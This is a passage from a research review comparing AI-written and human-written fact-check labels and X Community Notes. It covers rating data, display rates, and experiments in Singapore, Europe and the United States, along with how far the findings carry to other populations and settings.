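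The AI note writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 people and grouped the raters by viewpoint.

The percentages in the table are averages across notes. The last column comes from a statistical model of individual ratings on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows for some raters being more generous than others. The model estimates the AI advantage among centrist raters and how much that advantage changes among raters on either side of them.

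| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.098 − 0.003 = 0.095 |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012 |

An advantage of 0.098 is equivalent to about one rater in ten changing from "not helpful" to "helpful". Among right-leaning raters, the advantage is equivalent to about one in 80 changing, which is probably too small to distinguish from no difference.

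Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum. Their main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, suggests a limit to this. It implies:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

The advantage disappears at a viewpoint of about +0.55 and becomes a disadvantage further to the right. On the left, it lasts until about −1.0. The exact points depend on the curve shape Li and Bakker chose, but the group model also shows almost no advantage on the right. This doesn't fit the hypothesis that AI helps most with conservatives because they see it as neutral. It agrees better with the experiments by Shan and colleagues, in which AI labels outperformed human ones mainly among progressives.

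The AI advantage also varied by the subject of the post, and was largest on health (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are easy to find. On AI-generated content, where the system had no special tools for detecting fake images, the advantage was 0.031, which could be due to chance.

### What raters liked about the AI notes

Contributors can tick reasons for their ratings. The first two reasons in the table come from people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the rest from people who found it unhelpful or only somewhat helpful. Li and Bakker averaged the results over posts that had both AI-written and human-written notes.

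| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters thought AI notes had better sources and a more neutral tone than human-written ones, but the difference in how often they called each kind incorrect could be due to chance. The most common complaint specific to AI notes was that the post needed no note, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

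AI notes were also longer than human ones, averaging 36 words compared with 27, and had more links. They cited Reuters about five times as often, while human notes cited other posts on X more than four times as often. Any of these differences could affect ratings. When Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone, the AI advantage fell only from 0.104 to 0.088, so these features explain little of it. They did not adjust for the quality of the sources.

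The effect of the AI mark is harder to separate from the effect of the writing, because every AI note carried the mark and no human note did. The mark may have made raters more generous or more critical. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that 4.8% of contributors' suggestions for improving AI-drafted notes expressed opposition to using AI at all. If raters gave AI notes lower ratings because they oppose AI, the text was better than the ratings suggest. To measure the mark's effect, X would have to show it to some raters of a note and hide it from others.

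Ratings also come from volunteers who signed up to judge notes and choose which ones to rate. They may care more about sources and tone than most users do. A helpful rating does not show that the note changed the rater's belief. The rater may already have known that the post was false, or may admire the note's sources and still believe the post.

There is better evidence on what happens after X displays a note. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. But that research did not compare AI notes with human ones, so it doesn't show whether sharing depends on who wrote the note.

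### Why X displayed fewer of the AI notes

Although raters preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The main reason seems to be that the AI notes came later. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes had longer to collect ratings, and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Under the scoring formula, a note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even when raters like the notes equally.

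If this explanation is right, the gap should be smaller among notes that had similar chances to collect ratings. Li and Bakker tested this in several ways.

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings. But only 42% of the AI notes got that many, compared with 64% of the human ones, so the remaining AI notes may be unusually good or come from more prominent posts. Comparing notes written within an hour of each other avoids this problem. The gap in that comparison is small and could be due to chance, but the sample is only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones.

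Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that an early note could not benefit from a larger audience. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes had a reliably higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). With these ratings alone, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have qualified for display, but this difference was not reliable. Both percentages are low because the notes had only about eight ratings each.

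This analysis doesn't remove every effect of timing. Someone who reads two notes on the same post may find the second less useful because they already learned the facts from the first. Nobody outside X knows the order in which people read the notes.

Direct comparisons suggest that AI notes have only a small advantage on posts that also have human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2%. Li and Bakker also compared the scores that X's algorithm gave to each pair. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but in 46.4% when every post counted equally, because a post with several human notes contributes several pairs. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

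### What has changed since

Across all AI writers, however, X displayed a larger share of AI notes than of human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

Part of this difference comes from human notes that X could never have displayed. In 17.6% of the human notes, the contributor said the post was not misleading, while AI writers can submit notes only on posts they consider misleading. Without the "not misleading" notes, the human rate would be about 10.9%.

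The choice of posts probably matters more. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system picked, X displayed 18.0% of human notes, twice the rate for human notes in general. People write many notes on cryptocurrency spam and other posts that AI writers mostly skip, and a note on an obscure post may never get ten ratings. The R Street figures therefore don't show that AI writes better notes than people do on the same posts.

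The institute also found that, among notes on which raters had reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. This measure avoids penalising notes that few people rated. But it is still unfair to human notes, because raters can reject notes that vouch for a post but can't get those notes displayed.

AI's share of displayed notes has grown quickly. Soon after the programme began, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to a Tow Center count in Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but in June, X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of displayed notes.

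The Community Writer has largely removed the delay that hindered Li and Bakker's notes. It can see posts after a single sign of doubt, and when someone else also proposed a note on a post, it proposed its note first 60% of the time. It wrote 41% of the proposed notes, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

The system's success owes much to filtering as well as good writing. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and others reject weak drafts. On the second-smallest list of posts, the system drafted notes for 41,922 posts but submitted them for only 12,496. Another model checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. X also trained one of the writing models on what people had previously found helpful. The system is therefore designed to produce notes that raters like, which may not be the most accurate notes or the most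 likely to change readers' minds.

It is unclear whether AI notes add to human ones or replace them. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human note at all. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but people may not have noticed the post. R Street found that human notes stayed fairly steady, at 54,000 to 70,000 a month, while AI output grew. Chatbots may have had more effect on human participation. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok joined X.

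Since February 2026, X has also combined AI and human work in Collaborative Notes. AI drafts a note after an experienced contributor flags a post, then revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts and found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts. However, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful enough to be displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone.

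A shortage of ratings again partly explains the low display rate. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version of it, compared with 12 for notes by AI alone and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so a revised note needs many new raters. The posts also differed, since 76.5% of them had no other note, and some may have been harder to check. The low display rate therefore doesn't mean that raters dislike notes written by AI and people together.

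## How far the findings carry to other populations and settings

Most experiments that compare AI and human labels recruited Americans through online survey services. Horne and Hegemann used Prolific, and Liao and colleagues used CloudResearch. Broader research on corrections has a similar bias. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, note that almost 70% of the studies in a 2018 review of debunking had North American samples.

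An unrepresentative sample can make the comparison between AI and human labels misleading if a trait that is too common or too rare in the sample also affects which label works better. Having too many women in the sample, for example, makes no difference if women respond to both kinds of label the same way men do.

### How the American samples differ from the public

Hegemann compared the 1,450 Republicans in the experiment with Pew's figures for all Republicans.

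| Group | Hegemann's sample | All Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.8% | 47% |
| Aged 18–29 | 16.8% | 8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 49.6% | 27% |
| Aged 50 or over | 33.7% | 65% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 52.9% | 36% |

The weighted analysis corrects for these differences by counting some participants more than others. If it weighted by age alone, each person aged 50 or over would count about three and a half times as much as someone aged 30 to 49. AI labels still had a small lead over fact-checkers' labels after weighting, so the lead doesn't seem to come from the sample having too many young graduates.

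Weighting assumes that a 65-year-old Republican who takes paid surveys on Prolific responds like other Republicans of that age, but someone who earns money this way is probably more comfortable with software. Weighting also made the results less precise, raising the standard error for AI labels from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, roughly what an unweighted sample 40% of the size would have given.

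Horne's participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. About 54% called themselves liberal or very liberal, a quarter moderate, and a fifth conservative or very conservative. On average, they also leaned towards distrusting the news, scoring about −1.5 on a scale from −6 to +6.

The sample's skews in politics and trust may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. In Horne's estimates, AI's lead over fact-checkers was larger among conservatives, so a more conservative sample might have favoured AI more, although these political differences were not reliable. The lead was also larger among people who distrusted the news, so a more trusting sample would have favoured AI less.

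### How a different mix of readers can change the ranking

Suppose that labels lower belief in false posts by the following number of points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Readers | AI label | Fact-checkers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the news | 10 | 6 |
| Trust the news | 8 | 11 |

The average effect of a label depends on how many readers are in each group:

average effect = (share who distrust × effect on them) + (share who trust × effect on them)

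| Share who distrust the news | AI label | Fact-checkers' label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 43% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 9.2 | 8.0 |

Fact-checkers win in the first population and AI wins in the third, although each kind of reader responds in the same way in both. The two labels tie when the share of distrustful readers is:

fact-checkers' lead among the trusting / (that lead + AI's lead among the distrustful) = 3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43%

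Horne's own regression has a similar tipping point. It implies that:

fact-checkers' lead over AI = 0.076 × (average trust in the news) − 0.039

The lead is in points of total trust across four false posts, on a scale from −4 to +4. AI leads fact-checkers by about 0.15 points at the sample's average of −1.5. The two are level at an average of about +0.5, and fact-checkers would lead by about 0.11 points in a population with an average of +2.

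Applying these rough estimates to another country assumes that people there respond as Americans with the same level of trust do. An experiment in Singapore gives a reason to doubt this assumption.

### A fact-checking chatbot in Singapore

In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), Lim and Simon Perrault tested labels on 527 Singapore residents. Each participant saw 16 images of a WhatsApp-style chat in which a bot labelled a headline true or false. The bot attributed its verdict to Gov.sg (the government's information website), the newspaper The Straits Times, or an "Artificial Intelligence fact checking system", or gave no source.

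The bot's verdicts were deliberately wrong for half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. The researchers measured adherence, the share of headlines on which a participant's judgement agreed with the bot's verdict. If the headlines were otherwise comparable, someone who ignored the bot would agree with it about half the time, so adherence of 0.50 means the verdicts had no influence.

| Named source | All verdicts | "True" verdicts | "False" verdicts |
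|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.68 | 0.71 | about 0.65 |
| None | 0.61 | 0.56 | about 0.66 |
| The Straits Times and the government, averaged | 0.60 | about 0.59 | about 0.61 |

The newspaper scored 0.61 and the government 0.58. AI's overall lead over each of the others was reliable. Relative to the 0.50 baseline, people followed AI about twice as much as they followed the government.

The "false" column is calculated from the paper's averages. The paper prints 0.48 for AI's "false" verdicts, which can't be right because it is inconsistent with AI's average of 0.68. The 0.48 is probably the standard deviation, printed in the wrong place.

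Only the "false" verdicts resemble platform warnings. On those, AI led the two human sources by only about 0.04 and did no better than an unnamed source. Its lead over the human sources was about three times as large on "true" verdicts, so naming AI as the source mainly made people more willing to accept that a headline was accurate.

Following AI more closely did not make people more accurate overall, because half the verdicts were wrong and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On a four-point accuracy scale, people scored 3.02 when AI was right and 2.33 when it was wrong, compared with 2.92 and 2.44 across all sources.

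The researchers had expected people to follow the government most. Earlier surveys had found high trust in Singapore's government and mainstream media, and in one of them government channels were the most trusted of 11 sources of information. The participants also reported trusting the government most, with an average rating of 5.45 out of 7, compared with 5.01 for news outlets and 4.51 for AI. Yet they followed AI most closely, then news outlets, then the government.

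Lim suggests that people trust the government to provide news but not to check claims about itself. The headlines came from the government's own fact-checking website, and many concerned its policies, such as a false claim that it had proposed raising the population to 10 million. Some Singaporeans also see the country's news outlets as government mouthpieces, so AI was the only named source with no obvious stake in whether a headline was judged true. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and its sources didn't include an independent fact-checking organisation, which could have had the same advantage as AI.

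The paper also describes shuffling the order of the headlines, but it doesn't mention rotating them among the sources. If each headline always appeared with the same source, some of the differences between sources could come from the headlines.

### Other comparisons of AI and human sources

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xu and others with 543 participants, in which corrections credited to a government health authority worked better than those credited to a chatbot or to no particular source. A health authority has expertise in health claims and usually isn't defending its own record when it corrects one. How AI labels compare with human ones therefore depends partly on which humans the label names and whether they have an interest in the claim.

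The labels' relative effectiveness may also depend on the subject of the news. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, ran the same kind of experiment separately in South Korea and the United States. Their results suggest that AI fact-checks may work better for hard news, where claims are more straightforward, and human ones for soft news, which is more subjective. This fits the stereotype that machines are objective but lack human judgement. If the pattern holds, the labels could rank differently in experiments on politics and the economy than in experiments on celebrity gossip.

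AI may also be at a disadvantage when a label gives no evidence. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared human, AI and combined sources that corrected misinformation by citing either evidence or authority. AI lost credibility when it relied on authority, though less so among people with a strong machine heuristic or an authoritarian personality. A brief flag that shows only that an AI system disputes a post is closer to an appeal to authority than to an argument, so results from full fact-checks may overstate the credibility of AI flags.

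In conversation, a partner labeled as human may be more persuasive than one labeled as AI. In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived*, an AI system wrote all the replies, but belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 12.9 points out of 100 when the chat partner was labeled as human and by 7.1 when it was labeled as AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the labeled AI, although the positive stereotype of machines predicts the opposite.

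Some studies conducted outside the United States give only limited evidence about other populations. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, Shan's team included Britain to check that the results didn't depend on one country or political moment, but the British and American samples together had only 370 people. Chua and Han, who compared only AI sources, recruited their Singapore participants partly through personal contacts, and 45% were aged 21 to 30.

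### Countries where researchers have tested only human sources

Bruns and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on corrections outside the United States, but none of their corrections came from AI. In October 2022 they recruited 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, using quotas for age, gender and region. Each person read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw a "debunk", which refuted the claim after they read the article, and others saw a "prebunk", which warned them beforehand about common misleading tactics. Each message either named the European Commission as its source or named no source.

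All the messages reduced agreement with the false claim, roughly halving the odds of strong agreement. Naming the Commission made no reliable difference on average, but among people with low trust in the European Union, a debunk lowered the article's credibility less when it named the Commission. This resembles Horne's finding that human sources lose influence among people who distrust the news. Separate analyses of each country weaken this evidence, because the pattern was reliable only in Greece. The researchers also measured trust after participants had seen the messages, which could have changed people's answers.

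The effects differed between countries even with the same materials. Corrections lowered the credibility of the articles in Germany and Poland, less clearly in Ireland, and not in Greece. Willingness to share an article approvingly fell most clearly in Poland, while corrections had no reliable effect on it in Germany. Bruns and colleagues could not link these differences to any obvious national feature, such as average trust in the European Union. If the effects of identical corrections vary this much within the EU, American results are a poor basis for predicting that the gap between AI and human labels will be small elsewhere.

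Other international studies leave the same gap. In *Social Media Misinformation Wars*, Zhang, Peng and Zhu (2025) tested debunking by public health institutions in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. In *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues tested fact-check labels and community notes on 1,018 people in the Netherlands. Their "AI labels" marked images as AI-generated and did not present AI as the fact-checker. Hegemann cites Porter and Wood's research on human fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain as evidence that fact-checking generally corrects beliefs. But studies comparing human fact-checks with AI labels in African countries, India or Brazil are hard to find.

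Opinion surveys can't easily show how other populations would respond to these labels. *Perception of Artificial Intelligence and Informational Credibility in Journalistic Processes* reports how a representative sample of 2,004 people in Spain rated the credibility of information verified by AI and by journalists, but such ratings may not predict behavior. In Singapore, people followed most closely the source they said they trusted least.

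The findings also may not apply to messaging apps. WhatsApp, which 87% of Singapore's internet users had by 2020, encrypts messages so that outsiders can't read them. A user therefore has to forward a suspicious message to a fact-checking service before anyone can label it. People who do this already have doubts, so they may respond to a label differently from people who see an unrequested warning on Facebook or X.

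### Older people and people new to AI

Older adults are under-represented in both Lim's Singapore study and Hegemann's study. People aged 65 or over made up 9.1% of Lim's sample but 19.4% of the population, and participants had to be fluent in English, which many older Singaporeans are not. Horne examined whether politics, reasoning style and trust in the media changed the labels' effects, but not whether age did.

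People with little experience of AI don't necessarily distrust it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), only 9 of 74 older participants had used a large language model, compared with 47 of 56 younger ones, yet the two groups' trust in AI did not differ significantly. By contrast, *Generative AI use before medical visits* found that among people in Poland who had used AI for health questions, trust averaged 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. The Polish researchers recruited through social media and asked about AI in connection with medical care, where a mistake could be dangerous.

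Research on age and trust in other technology is just as mixed. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists studies in which younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did, and others in which younger people trusted self-driving cars and customer-service chatbots less. Views also varied among the older adults interviewed for *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*. Some didn't care whether a health presenter was AI as long as the advice made sense, while others rejected AI completely.

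None of these studies tested veracity labels. The closest evidence is Hegemann's weighted analysis, which gave people aged 50 or over nearly twice the influence they had in the raw sample. With this weighting, AI labels lowered engagement by 2.5 points instead of 2.3. If older Republicans had ignored AI labels, the effect should have shrunk, unless the adjustments for sex, ethnicity and education hid the change. An experiment would still need to recruit older people by phone or in person to include those who rarely go online.

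### What a real feed would change

Experimental conditions can make all labels look more effective than they would be in ordinary use. In that case, the effects will shrink on a real platform, but the ranking of label sources will stay the same. The ranking could reverse if the conditions favour one source over another.

Attention could do either. Horne asked two rating questions and an open question about every post, so participants had to consider posts they might normally scroll past. In a real feed:

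average effect = share of readers who notice the label × effect on those who notice it

Which label lowers belief more overall can depend on how many readers notice each one. Suppose an AI label lowers belief by 8 points among people who notice it, and a fact-checkers' label lowers it by 10. If half of all readers notice each label, the average effects are 4 and 5 points, and the fact-checkers' label still lowers belief more. But if 60% notice the AI label and only 40% notice the other, the effects are 4.8 and 4.0 points, and the AI label lowers belief more. The AI source seemed to stand out to Horne's participants, so unequal attention is a real possibility.

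Stated intentions probably exaggerate the effects of all labels, since agreeing with a warning in a survey has no consequences. They could also distort the ranking of AI and human labels. On a real platform, friends can see that someone has shared a disputed post, and that person may find it more embarrassing to ignore Reuters than an AI system, or the reverse. Hegemann's simulated feed recorded clicks, but no friends were watching, and participants engaged with more than half of the false posts, far more than people normally do while scrolling.

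Some evidence suggests that laboratory results on misinformation hold outside the laboratory. Horne points to Lin and colleagues' accuracy advertisements, which went to 33 million Facebook users and 75,000 Twitter users and had the effect that earlier experiments predicted. But the advertisements were general reminders, so the result doesn't show whether differences between named sources would also hold outside the laboratory.

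Short experiments are likely to overstate how long a label's effect lasts. Bruns and colleagues note that their corrections came immediately before or after the misinformation, which may have inflated the effects. Time alone would probably weaken the effects of both AI and human labels. Repeated exposure is more likely to change which label works better, because readers learn how often each source is wrong. An AI label that does well in a ten-minute experiment could become less effective than a human one after several weeks of visible mistakes, or more effective if it proved more reliable than people expected.

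Kim and Lee's results suggest that the choice of topics could also reverse the ranking of AI and human labels. Many experiments use politics or COVID-19, where people already have opinions about the human authorities involved. Lim recommends including sport, entertainment and science, where a government or news outlet has less at stake.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed. Lim checked that the Singapore headlines were still accurate in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Horne collected data soon after its release, and Hegemann in September 2025, when users could already ask Grok about posts on X. Participants in these studies may have pictured very different systems when they read "AI". The reputation of fact-checkers has changed too, so a ranking that was accurate one year may be wrong a few years later.

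Data from live platforms avoid many of these problems but introduce others. The people who rate AI-written notes on X are making real decisions, but they are volunteers who choose which notes to rate. A stronger test would randomly vary the source named on real labels and follow ordinary users for months. As Horne points out, researchers can rarely run such tests without a platform's cooperation, so the platforms mostly have to run them.
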